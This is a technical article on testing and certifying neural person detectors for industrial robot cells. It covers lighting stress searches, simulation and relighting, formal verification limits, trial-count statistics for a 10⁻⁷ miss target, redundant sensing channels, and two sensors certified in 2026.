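A worst-case search uses each result to choose the next light, as an attacker would. The difference is that the tester can control the lamps, read all the scores and stay within the envelope. For one entry, a useful quantity to minimise is

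M = max over t [ max over i sᵢ(t) ] − τ

where sᵢ(t) is the confidence score of candidate i on the person in frame t, the frames are those within the response time, and τ is the threshold. If one detection stops the robot, M is negative exactly when the detector has missed the entry. A small positive M marks a near miss, which a simple count of misses would ignore.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a program that searches for worst cases. It spreads trial points evenly over the permitted range, selects those with the most extreme outputs, and looks for worse points nearby. A computer could search the lamp levels, directions and timing of a lighting rig in the same way. A mannequin can stand in for a person during most of the search, provided testers repeat the worst conditions with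 people afterwards.

A failure may exist even if the search finds none. SobolBox gave the wrong answer in 2 of 21 cases involving image generators, and its developer calls its reports of no failure "high-confidence but unsound". On a physical rig, people also move slightly differently each time, so the search may respond to chance differences in movement instead of the light. The engineer should repeat each of the worst conditions with new people before deciding that the light caused the misses.

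The search result also cannot be averaged with the random sample. If a detector fails in 30 of 200 searched conditions, the 15 per cent measures how well the search worked. To include such a failure in the miss rate, the engineer has to estimate how often that lighting condition occurs and separately measure how often the detector misses people in it.

### What recordings and simulation can replace

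Replaying saved footage is the simplest substitute for new trials. The engineer runs the old and new versions of the network on the same recorded entries and compares the results. This works for changes to the network or the threshold, but not for changes to the exposure control, because the exposure is already fixed in the recording. The engineer should save the sensor's raw values where possible, since compression discards some of the noise and fine detail.

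Relighting creates new lighting from photographs of a real scene. The engineer photographs a motionless person or mannequin under each lamp separately and then adds the images:

I = a₁ × I₁ + a₂ × I₂ + …

Each I is the image under one lamp, and each a is the chosen strength of that lamp. If a pixel records 100 units under the ceiling lamp and 400 under a window lamp, doubling the first and halving the second gives 200 + 200 = 400. The method works because light adds up, but it requires raw values that are proportional to the light and not saturated.

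Software that simulates dim light by scaling down a bright image has to add noise, because noise is stronger relative to the signal in dim light and scaling does not reproduce this. It also has to add motion blur if the camera would lengthen its exposure.

A full simulation renders the room, the people and the light from a three-dimensional model. It can cover a year of sun positions and thousands of paths, and can show where a pallet hides someone. It reproduces folds in clothing, reflections and scattered light in the lens less reliably, and these also cause some missed detections. Simulation is therefore most useful for choosing which conditions to test physically.

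To check a simulation or relighting method, the engineer uses it to reproduce some of the physical entries, with the same people, clothing, paths and light. These entries must not have been used to adjust the simulation. The engineer should first compare the images, including brightness, noise and saturated areas, and then the confidence scores and missed entries.

The overall rate of agreement can mislead here. Consider an invented comparison of 200 entries:

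| | Missed in simulation | Reported in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on the rig | 12 | 8 |
| Reported on the rig | 10 | 170 |

The simulated and real results agree on 182 of the 200 entries, or 91 per cent. But the simulation predicted only 12 of the 20 real misses, and a simulation that never predicted a miss would agree on 90 per cent. The eight misses it failed to predict are the dangerous errors, and the engineer needs to find out whether they share a cause. If all eight involved glare, the simulation might still be useful for dim light.

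### Proving that a change in brightness causes no miss

Formal verification uses mathematics to cover every value in a range instead of testing some of them. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives a simple example: the 2021 text takes one picture of a dog and asks for a proof that the network recognises a dog in every slightly brighter or darker version. For a person detector, the equivalent statement is

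for every b from −β to β: max over i sᵢ(x₀ + b) ≥ τ

Here x₀ is one recorded image, b is the amount added to every pixel value, and β is the largest change allowed. If the proof succeeds, no brightness change in that range makes the detector miss the person in that image. The proof does not cover the next image, in which the person has taken a step. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes this kind of local robustness as the only property that existing methods can verify for neural object detectors.

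Most verification tools calculate a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network, layer by layer. These limits are often wider than necessary. Suppose a detector's score is 0.5 + p − q, where p and q are pixel values of 0.5 and 0.4. The score is 0.6, and brightening both pixels by the same amount does not change it. But a tool that lets each pixel vary independently by up to 0.1 calculates a score between 0.4 and 0.8. If the detection threshold is 0.5, the tool cannot prove that the detector works under this lighting change, even though the detector does. A failed proof therefore does not show that the detector would miss a person.

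*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) reduces this problem by adding a brightness input to the network that changes all the pixels together. Existing tools can then process the enlarged network. Contrast is harder because it multiplies the pixel values. When both the contrast and the image vary, this multiplication is nonlinear, and most tools handle only linear operations. One of the two therefore has to be fixed, whereas brightness can vary together with pixel noise.

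Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, applied such proofs to a network that locates a runway in images of 256 by 256 pixels. The network has about 17 million weights, with three convolutional layers, which look for local patterns, and three fully connected layers. A proof succeeded if it showed that the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

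The other results in this table come from the competition, an annual comparison of verification tools, and show the best tool in each case.

| Network | Size | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway detector | 256 × 256 pixels | brightness by 0.004 | 94.4% of images proved |
| Runway detector | 256 × 256 pixels | brightness by 0.008 | 66.7% proved |
| Runway detector | 256 × 256 pixels | contrast by 0.01 | 82.5% proved |
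| Runway detector | 256 × 256 pixels | contrast by 0.03 | 38.1% proved |
| Cut-down YOLOv2 | 52 × 52 pixels | small changes to all pixels | 66 of 72 cases proved, 6 undecided |
| Small YOLO network | 100,000 weights | two variable inputs | 11 cases proved, failures found in 28 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million weights | from one pixel to all pixels | 18 of 18 cases proved |

These changes are much smaller than those in a robot cell. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a brightness change of 0.008 is about 2 levels out of 255, a tenth of the change that a lamp dimming by 10 per cent can cause. The results also depend heavily on how the limits are calculated. At a brightness change of 0.004, a cruder method proved nothing.

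The runway network always outputs one box and no confidence score, so it cannot fail to report an object. The proof covers only the box's position. Cohen and colleagues left YOLO detectors and the removal of overlapping boxes for later work.

The YOLO result in the competition is closer to what a robot cell needs, because the test requires at least one box to keep reporting the object above a threshold. But a 1,920 by 1,080 image has about 770 times as many values as a 52 by 52 image. A person 60 pixels wide in the large image would be less than 2 pixels wide in the small one. The VGG16 result shows that the limits depend on the size of the permitted change and the structure of the network, as well as the number of weights.

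*ROSAR* (2024) judged formal verification infeasible in most cases for the detectors that people normally install, and *LipSSD* (2026) describes it as not yet applicable to large detection models. Randomised smoothing, an alternative, runs the detector on many noisy copies of an image and derives a guarantee from the results. One version discussed in *LipSSD* used 2,000 copies for each detection. At 30 frames per second, that would require 60,000 network runs per second, and the guarantee would still cover small pixel changes, not a range of lighting.

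A successful proof applies only to the exact network the tool analysed. Installers often convert networks to less precise numbers to make them faster, and the converted network needs its own proof. Ladner and colleagues warn that rounding can change the result in borderline cases. Verification tools can also be wrong. In a main track of 3,373 cases, the competition's organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning tool and 94 from another. Formal verification can therefore add evidence about a small network or a narrow change, but it cannot yet replace the lighting tests.

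### Testing errors and their traces in the records

**Tuning on the test set.** Suppose an engineer tries 20 versions of a detector on the same 200 entries and keeps the best. If every version has a true miss rate of 5 per cent, or 10 entries on average, and their misses are independent, the best will typically miss only about 5, so the reported miss rate will be about half the true one. This kind of tuning shows up in the log as a change in the threshold or the network's checksum between runs on the same entries. The remedy is to run the final version once on a separate set of entries that the developers have never used.

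Developers can also tune on the test set without noticing. Kurzidem and colleagues propose repeated rounds of testing and improvement, which are sensible during development, but a recording that has influenced the design can no longer serve as an independent final test.

**Automatic exposure.** The stereo specification lists automatic adjustment among the influences that must not reduce detection below the stated limits. If a tester locks the exposure at the best value for each condition, the test omits the second or so when the installed camera would still be adjusting. The logged exposure and gain then stay the same in every frame, even while the lux reading rises tenfold.

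Automatic exposure can cause the opposite problem, because the image then depends on what the camera recorded before the person entered. If the tester waits a minute after every lighting change, every entry begins with a settled image. If the wait varies, two entries at the same illuminance can have different exposures. The log has to include the exposure, gain and time of the last lighting change for anyone to notice either problem.

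Using a mannequin instead of a person can make detection harder or easier, because a mannequin has no natural gait, gives off no body heat for a thermal camera, and may reflect infrared light differently from skin. Kurzidem and colleagues combine their neural detector with conventional motion detection, which would not respond to a mannequin standing still. If the tester pulled the mannequin through the cell on a trolley, the motion detector might respond to the trolley. The stereo specification likewise advises keeping the fixture that holds a test piece out of the camera's view.

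A reviewer can recognize a mannequin in the recordings by a posture that stays identical over many frames, or by a detection box that includes the stand. To justify using a mannequin, the tester needs paired runs with a person in the same place, clothing and light. Similar results in good light are not enough, because results for the mannequin and the person may differ only when the image is poor.

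Ten minutes of video of one person contains 18,000 near-identical frames but only one entry, so counting frames can make a small test look much larger than it is. Timestamps show this problem, as do long runs of frames with the same person, clothing and lamp settings. The engineer should count separate entries and list how many people, days and lighting set-ups they cover.

The same similarity is a problem when developers randomly split the frames of one video between training and testing, because nearly every test frame then has a close copy in the training data. Developers can find this overlap by checking file names and timestamps. To prevent it, they have to keep each recording, and preferably all recordings of a given person, entirely in either the training set or the test set.

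Lighting can also be confounded with other factors. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of data in which all the good examples come from bright daytime scenes and all the bad ones from the dark. A table of people, postures and outcomes against lighting conditions shows such gaps before anyone draws conclusions from the miss rate.

A network retrained after the test is a new detector, even if its average accuracy is the same. Testers can detect retraining by checking whether the installed system's checksum differs from the one in the test report, or whether its training date is later than the test. Replaying the saved entries quickly shows which old results have changed. New physical tests are still necessary where the training data or camera settings have changed, and the final set must be new if the developers used the old one to decide what to retrain.

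## How many trials the target demands

Suppose an engineer tests 20 entries in each of 24 lighting conditions and the detector reports everyone in time. The true miss probability could still be as high as 0.6 per cent per entry, which is 62,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷. To show that the detector meets that limit, the engineer would need about 30 million independent entries without a miss.

### The upper limit after a test

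If the true miss probability per entry is m, the chance of getting through n independent entries without a miss is

(1 − m)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nm)

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

m = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that a detector with m above the limit would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time, not that m has a 95 per cent probability of lying below the limit.

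If the detector misses one person, the engineer adds the probabilities of the two results at least that good, no misses and one miss, so the equation becomes (1 + nm)e^(−nm) = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 4.74 / n. The last column of the table assumes one entry every ten seconds, day and night.

| Limit per entry | Entries needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses | Time with no miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
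| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 | 35 days |
| 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ (stereo camera figure) | 10.3 million | 16.4 million | 21.7 million | 3.3 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million | 9.5 years |

People could not keep up that pace. At two minutes per entry, 30 million entries would take 114 years without a break.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply the same formula to fatal accidents in automated driving. They estimate that labelling the test images alone would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros. Labelling is much cheaper in a robot cell, where a light barrier can record each entry, but a single test rig still cannot produce enough entries.

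A detector's true miss probability also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the probability is half the limit, the detector completes the test without a miss only 22 per cent of the time. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it needs a miss probability of 1/58 of the limit.

The engineer has to set the number of entries and the permitted number of misses in advance. If the engineer plans 10.3 million entries but extends the test to 16.4 million after one miss, a detector exactly at the limit would have a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent. If developers retrain the network to remove the cause of the miss, the count starts again from zero.

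### Meeting the limit in every lighting condition

These figures assume that the mix of lighting conditions in the trials matches actual use. If each of 20 lighting conditions has to meet the 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ target separately, the total rises to 207 million entries, which would take 65 years at one entry every ten seconds.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results that a safety argument relies on. With 20 conditions, the 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent for each, and the total number of trials doubles to about 413 million. The correction is needed if the engineer approves the conditions one by one. It is stricter than necessary if the robot may run only when all 20 have passed, because testing each condition at 5 per cent already gives a single bad condition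 at least a 95 per cent chance of preventing approval.

A less demanding rule allows a higher miss probability in rare light. If low sun accounts for 1 per cent of entries, a miss probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ in low sun uses a tenth of the overall limit, and about a million entries are enough to demonstrate it. However, a worker whose shift always begins in low sun would then face up to ten times the risk allowed by the overall limit.

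A result from one condition cannot be assumed to hold in another. Patel and Jung studied a laser-based car detector that rejects uncertain detections to limit the share of wrong detections among those it accepts. When they counted single frames, thresholds chosen in clear weather could let that share exceed a 10 per cent limit in rain. Where a transferred threshold still met a 1 per cent limit, it accepted at most 29 per cent of the correct detections. A person detector adjusted in this way would have few false alarms but many misses.

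### Why frames do not count as trials

At 30 frames per second, a camera records 30 million frames in less than 12 days, so it is tempting to count frames instead of entries. But successive frames show nearly the same scene. If the results of any two frames in an entry have correlation ρ, the design effect for k frames is

D = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

and the k frames carry about as much information as k / D independent ones. With 30 frames and a correlation of 0.9, D is 1 + 29 × 0.9 = 27.1, so the 30 frames count as about 1.1 trials. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they count as only 7.7.

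Entries can also be correlated, for instance when the same people walk through the same light all afternoon. If the correlation between entries is ρ, the equivalent number of independent trials approaches 1/ρ as the number of entries grows. With a correlation of 0.05, a session counts for at most 20 independent trials, however long it lasts.

The strength of the correlation depends on the cause of the errors. *The missing link* (2021) gives an example from automated driving of a sensor that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Errors caused by rain can be independent from one moment to the next, while errors caused by the car's reflective surface continue for as long as the car is in view. Errors caused by low sun behind a worker are more like those from the reflective surface.

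Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, show how much assuming independence can change a conclusion. In their example, a tracker puts the probability that a car is present at 99.9 per cent, and the detector then misses the car three times in a row. If the misses are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance, the probability that the car is still there falls to 11 per cent. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 87.5 per cent, and in the recording the detector did find the car again. A tracker that assumed independent misses could likewise treat a worker who is still in the cell as having left.

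When Patel and Jung treated frames as independent, they could tell clearly whether the detector met its limit in 168 of 240 comparisons, but only in 5 when they counted whole recordings from the same data. Demonstrating a limit of 1 per cent takes at least 299 independent recordings, but the two public datasets had only 150 and 45 available for testing.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* assumes that images are independent only when setting a requirement. The aircraft braking system it describes must detect a sign in at least six of 12 images, which permits a miss rate of 10 per cent per image under that assumption. Successive images are correlated, according to the paper, so the same calculation cannot verify that the finished system meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Testing that target directly would take about 15,000 independent approaches to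 a sign without a failure. This is feasible, but the robot cell's limit is 2,000 times stricter.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Several methods reduce the number of trials by adding an assumption. The figures in the table are for a limit of 10⁻⁷ and come from the examples below.

| Method | Trials in the example | Added assumption | Light that can break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 3,000 | The engineer knows where misses occur and how common that light is | A harmful combination that nobody included |
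| Extreme-value model | 100,000 | Near misses predict complete misses | Backlight that removes the person's outline at once |
| Prior evidence | 8.3 million | The detector is probably much better than required | Light that was absent during development |
| Operating data | 30 million, in nine months | Other cells resemble this one | A window that the other cells lack |
| Two channels | 12,000 | The channels miss people independently | Glare that reaches both |

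**Importance sampling** generalises the earlier correction for testing rare light more often than it occurs. If p(x) is the frequency of light x in use and q(x) its frequency in the test, the estimate is

m ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where the sum covers only the missed entries. Suppose that all misses occur in low sun, which accounts for one entry in 10,000. If the engineer tests only in low sun, the limit there is 10⁻³, and 3,000 entries without a miss are enough. But suppose welding flashes on dark overalls are equally common and the detector misses one in ten of those entries. The true miss probability is then at least 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the limit, and the test contains no such entry.

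*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the usual checks may not reveal this error. In its example, a system fails at both extremes of a normally distributed quantity, but the test concentrates on one. If failures occur above 4 and below −3 standard deviations and samples are drawn only around 4, the estimated failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The true value is 1.4 × 10⁻³, about 44 times higher. The estimate still looks precise because the samples agree closely.

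One remedy is to learn a region that contains all the failures and use it to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure. This requires that any condition more extreme than a failure also causes a failure. A neural detector's errors may not follow this pattern as the light increases. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers guarantees for a finite number of samples, but these account only for chance variation, not for wrong assumptions about how often each kind of light occurs.

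**Extreme-value models** use near misses to estimate how often misses occur. For each entry, the engineer records the margin by which the highest confidence score exceeds the threshold. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 entries have a margin below 0.20, 100 below 0.16 and 10 below 0.12. The number falls to a tenth with every step of 0.04. If this pattern continues, the margin falls below zero in one entry in 10 million (10⁻⁷). In practice, engineers fit a curve, often a generalised Pareto distribution, to the smallest margins.

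Backlight can break the pattern by reducing a high score to zero without any near misses. If this happened once in a million entries, the miss probability would be at least ten times the limit, but a test of 100,000 entries would still have a 90 per cent chance of containing no such failure.

Bayesian statistics combines **prior evidence**, meaning what an engineer believed before the test, with the test result. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the average estimate is 1 / (n + 2), so ten million trials give 10⁻⁷. This takes two thirds fewer trials than setting an upper limit of 10⁻⁷, but it supports a weaker claim, because under the same prior there is still a 37 per cent probability that the true value is above 10⁻⁷. *A Safety Framework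 for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a uniform prior can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare, because it adds unjustified assumptions.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The engineer states only a confidence θ that the miss probability is already below a stricter goal ε, and the method assumes the least favourable prior that fits this statement. After n independent trials without a miss, the confidence that m is within the limit b is at least

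θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With b = 10⁻⁷ and ε = 10⁻⁸, an engineer who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs 8.3 million trials to reach 95 per cent. One who starts with 50 per cent needs 33 million, slightly more than the rule of three requires. The reduction in trials therefore comes almost entirely from the initial confidence, and an engineer would need strong evidence to be 90 per cent sure that a neural detector is ten times better than required.

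Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the method to trials that may be correlated. They find that an engineer with too little initial confidence can become less confident after a long test without failures. One explanation is that a long run of successes can come from an unreliable system that stayed in favourable conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate a related quantity, the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future. A factory may find this easier to use than a limit per entry.

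Operating data can supply the large number of entries needed. If people enter each of a thousand cells ten times an hour, and each cell runs 4,000 hours a year, the cells record 30 million entries in nine months. During that time, a certified laser scanner can protect the workers and register entries that the network misses. All the cells have to use the same network and settings throughout.

Even so, 30 million entries in old cells provide little evidence about a new cell with different windows, because each cell counts as one trial for that question. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen cells has a lighting problem, up to 0.3 per cent of all such cells could still have one. Simulation could produce the entries faster, but He, Fan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* that it can underestimate the risk because simulated conditions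 differ from real ones.

**Two channels** can share the target if the robot stops whenever either one reports a person. If each misses a person with probability p and their misses have correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give the probability that both miss as approximately

m ≈ p² + ρp

The table shows what each channel has to achieve for m to stay at 10⁻⁷. The trial counts assume no misses and use 97.5 per cent confidence for each channel, which keeps the combined confidence at 95 per cent.

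| Correlation between misses | Permitted miss probability per channel | Trials per channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 370,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 million |
| 0.6 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 22 million |

If the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.6, testing the channels on separate entries would take 44 million trials, more than testing the pair directly. Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of two networks that classified small images of letters or everyday objects. Training the networks on different data lowered the correlation somewhat, but changing the architecture made almost no difference. The networks were simple and classified the same images, so channels that use different sensors may have less correlated errors.

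The engineer also has to prove that the correlation is low. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so showing that the correlation is no larger than 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ would take tens of millions of trials, about as many as a direct test. The two-channel method therefore saves trials only if the engineer can justify independence in some other way, such as by using sensors that respond to different physical effects.

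### Worst-case searches and frequencies

If an adversarial search finds a miss that recurs with new people, then some light within the range searched can make the detector miss people. The search doesn't measure how often this would happen in a factory, because it selects for light that lowers the detector's score, while factory light depends on the weather and the work schedule.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes guided searches that found failures in a commercial automated trucking system where random simulation found none. Both results can be correct, since a failure may be too rare to appear in a random sample.

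Even with real images, the way they are selected can make a miss rate misleading. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), a detector found 4.5 per cent of the pedestrians in randomly chosen driving images and 12.7 per cent in images chosen for their high risk. The rate was higher because the high-risk images contained more pedestrians and the detector found at least one in more of them, not because it was more reliable in dangerous situations.

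A measured frequency is equally uninformative about an attacker. He and colleagues define the remaining risk as an average over the situations that occur in use:

R = E_P[f(x)]

Here f(x) is 1 if situation x is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and P describes how often each situation occurs. The weather does not depend on the robot's weaknesses, so the engineer can estimate from records how often each kind of weather occurs. An attacker chooses situations that exploit those weaknesses, which changes P. He et al. therefore propose assuming the worst case, within reasonable limits, when people try to defeat a safety measure. A detector with a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ in ordinary use could miss every person who enters under an attacker's light.

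Testing random light patterns does not solve this problem, because an attacker needs to find only one pattern that causes a miss. Even if 30 million random patterns caused no misses, up to one in every ten million possible patterns could still cause a miss. On a grid of 32 by 32 lit or dark squares, that could be as many as 10³⁰¹ patterns.

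## Design measures against misses

A robot cell can be safe even if nobody can prove that its neural detector misses fewer than one entry in ten million. Another sensor can stop the robot instead, or the designer can make the lighting that causes misses less frequent. The table starts with the measure that most reduces reliance on the neural detector.

| Measure | What the neural detector still has to do | Main cost | What still gets through |
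|---|---|---|---|
| A conventional sensor stops the robot | Adjust the speed | Stops for any object | People the conventional sensor cannot detect |
| A second channel | Share the detection of people | False stops from both channels | Causes that affect both channels |
| Monitoring the light | Meet the target inside the lighting envelope | Stops in bad light | Local or unfamiliar disturbances |
| Controlling the light | Meet the target in steadier light | Equipment and upkeep | Open blinds, failed lamps |
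| Robust training | Meet the whole target | Data, computing time, new weaknesses | Light and patterns absent from the training |

### Letting a conventional sensor stop the robot

A laser scanner or another certified sensor stops the robot when anything enters the protective field, whatever the neural detector reports. Outside that field, the detector can slow the robot or warn the operator, the two responses that the University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* proposes for a camera-based network. If the detector misses someone, the robot keeps its full speed until the person enters the protective field and the sensor stops it.

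This works only if the protective field is large enough for a robot at full speed. If the total stopping time is 0.5 seconds at full speed and 0.3 seconds at reduced speed, the older distance formula requires a field of 1,650 mm for full speed and 1,330 mm for reduced speed. A designer who chooses 1,330 mm because the network will already have slowed the robot makes the network part of the safety function again.

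A network that can override the scanner to keep the robot running when a driverless vehicle enters the scanner's field could also keep it running when a person enters, if it misclassifies the person as a vehicle. Warning people before they reach the field reduces needless stops without this risk.

The conventional sensor can be a radar instead of a scanner. Texas Instruments (2025) describes one with an outer zone that slows the robot and an inner zone that stops it.

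The drawback is that pallets and vehicles also stop the robot. Mark Gagas of Sensory Robotics, a US maker of safety systems, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that restarting after a full stop can take up to 10 minutes. His company sells a way to avoid such stops, so this is probably near the upper end. Three needless stops of that length would take up 6 per cent of an eight-hour shift. With an automatic restart after 10 seconds, they would take up 0.1 per cent, so the restart procedure can matter more than the number of stops.

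### Two certifications from 2026

Two products that received safety certification in 2026 could take over stopping the robot in this way. Sensory Robotics' SR-1 surrounds an industrial robot with a three-dimensional safety zone. It uses time-of-flight sensing, which calculates distance from the time light takes to return. ADAR One, from the Norwegian company Sonair, does the same with ultrasound.

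| | SR-1 | ADAR One |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying body | UL | exida |
| Rating | UL 1740; PL d, Category 3 | PL d, Category 2; SIL 2 |
| PFH | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| What causes a stop | A person or object too close to the robot | Any sufficiently large object in the zone |
| Learned person classifier | None described | None described |

UL 1740 is a North American safety standard for robots, and SIL 2 is a grade from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function. Category 2 relies instead on regular automatic tests of a single channel.

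**SR-1.** *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (Vision Systems Design, 2026), the company's announcement, describes the sensing without mentioning a learned person classifier. In Makaryan's interview *5 Q’s With Mark Gagas, Vice President of Sensory Robotics*, Gagas described safety applications built on 3D point clouds and mentioned AI only for analysing the data they collect. However, he said in fineeng.eu's *Competitive Advantage* that the system can ignore known vehicles while still protecting people. He did not explain how it tells them apart, which could be by a learned model, the vehicle's shape or a signal from the vehicle. The certification is therefore not evidence that a learned person detector can reach PL d.

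**ADAR One.** The sensor's safety function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, according to exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026). Sonair's *ADAR One user manual* explains that the sensor sends out a pulse, locates the echoes from their arrival times at several receivers, and stops the machine if any echo comes from inside the zone. This process does not involve deciding whether the object is a person. Sonair's *ADAR One EU Declaration of Conformity* lists IEC TS 62998-3, but that specification covers both learned and conventional algorithms, so the listing does not show that the sensor uses a learned one.

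The certificate lists 150 undetected dangerous hardware failures per billion hours, which equals the PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the PFH does not count people missed because their clothes return too weak an echo. Sonair tested detection separately, using cylinders 70 mm wide for legs and 155 mm wide for the torso, each wrapped in two layers of corduroy. The manual warns that fur, faux fur and other very soft materials can make detection less likely.

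An integrator would also have to check the sensor's demand rate and detection range before using it in the example cell. The manual lists a demand rate of four per hour, but people enter this cell ten times an hour. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* gives a range of 5 m, but the manual limits safety-related detection of a torso to 3 m, so a cell 6 m square would probably need several sensors.

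Both products came after another certified 3D sensor, a time-of-flight camera at the next lower performance level (Allinson, 2023, *SICK launches ‘first’ 3D ToF camera with PL c*).

### Adding a channel that fails for other reasons

If the neural detector must perform part of the safety function, a second channel can detect some of the people it misses. The robot stops when either channel detects a person. This reduces misses but increases false stops, because a false detection on either channel also stops the robot.

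The benefit depends on whether the same cause can defeat both. The table gives the likely effect of several causes on common sensors.

| Cause | Colour camera | Infrared depth camera | Laser scanner | Radar | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun in the field of view | Loses contrast | Loses signal | May lose signal | None | None |
| Strong infrared lamp | Little, with an infrared filter | Loses signal | May lose signal | None | None |
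| Room lamps fail | Loses the image | Little | None | None | None |
| Dark overalls | Weak outline | Weak reflection | Weaker reflection | None | None |
| Fur or open foam | None | Little | Little | Little | Weak echo |

Suppose a colour camera and an infrared depth camera each miss one entry in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both cameras would miss the same person once in a million entries. But if low sun causes half of each camera's misses, and always blinds both at once, both miss one entry in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. At ten entries an hour, that is one missed person every 200 hours.

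Replacing the depth camera with an ultrasonic sensor that also misses one entry in 1,000 would remove the sun as a shared cause of misses. The joint miss probability would then be 10⁻⁶, which is still ten times the limit, and even this assumes that misses in the two channels do not cluster in the same season. Low sun and fur-lined coats are both more common in winter. If all the misses in both channels fell in the same quarter of the year, each channel would miss 4 in 1,000 entries during those months, and the joint miss probability over the year would rise to 4 × 10⁻⁶.

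Redundant electronics do not solve this problem. The Robot Report explains that the standards for a system such as Veo Robotics' FreeMove require that no single hardware failure can create an unsafe situation. FreeMove monitors the cell with time-of-flight cameras, each containing two sensors that the system can compare to detect a broken one. But both sensors measure the same scene in the same infrared light, so sunlight could weaken both signals without any hardware failing. The system is safe in such light only if it stops when depth readings are missing.

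Adding a sensor that uses a different physical principle also makes deliberate attacks harder, because a projector has no effect on an ultrasonic sensor. But the experiments with reflective tape and cold patches show that infrared and thermal channels have their own weaknesses. ADAR One triggers a stop when it detects ultrasonic interference. The user can set it to tolerate several disturbed pulses first, or to require several detections before a stop. Raising the total of these two settings from zero to five lengthens the response time from 112 to 389 milliseconds at the fastest setting, so a person can walk 44 cm farther before the sensor responds.

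### Three networks on the same cameras

In *KoARob*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif combined three neural networks that each estimate the positions of a worker's joints in a different way. VoxelKeypointFusion first draws a box around each person and then locates the joints inside it. PlaneSweepPosePlus detects people and joints in one step and compares the camera views to estimate depth. SimpleDepthPose detects visible joints directly and takes their distance from the cameras' depth images.

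Ten people sorted returned parcels beside a KUKA robot while five stereo cameras recorded them. The researchers labelled 1,100 images in sequences of a few seconds, at ten images a second. They counted a person as found if the estimated joint positions were on average less than 500 mm from the true ones.

| Network | People missed | Joints not found within 500 mm | Predictions that matched nobody | Images per second |
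|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 6.2 |
| PlaneSweepPosePlus | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 8.6 |
| SimpleDepthPose | 0% | 2.1% | 11.1% | 22.7 |

Bermuth and colleagues then combined the networks' outputs in two ways. One version stopped the robot whenever the networks disagreed about the number of people or the positions of their joints. The other accepted every joint that any network reported and kept the robot away from all of them. Neither version missed a person or a joint in the test images.

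The version that stops on disagreement would have stopped the robot in 21.4 per cent of images. With a worker always present, that would be about 1.7 hours of an eight-hour shift. Bermuth and colleagues expect the stops to cluster in places the cameras see poorly, so the robot could stand still for as long as someone works there. The version that accepts every joint does not stop for disagreement, but 11.7 per cent of the joints it reported were more than 500 mm from the real ones, so the robot would sometimes avoid body parts that were not there.

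The result is weaker evidence for redundancy than it seems, because SimpleDepthPose alone had already found every person. Combining the networks improved only the detection of joints. The sample is also small, at about 37 runs if each contained 30 images. A system that missed everyone in 8 per cent of such runs would still have a 5 per cent chance of showing no miss in 37 runs.

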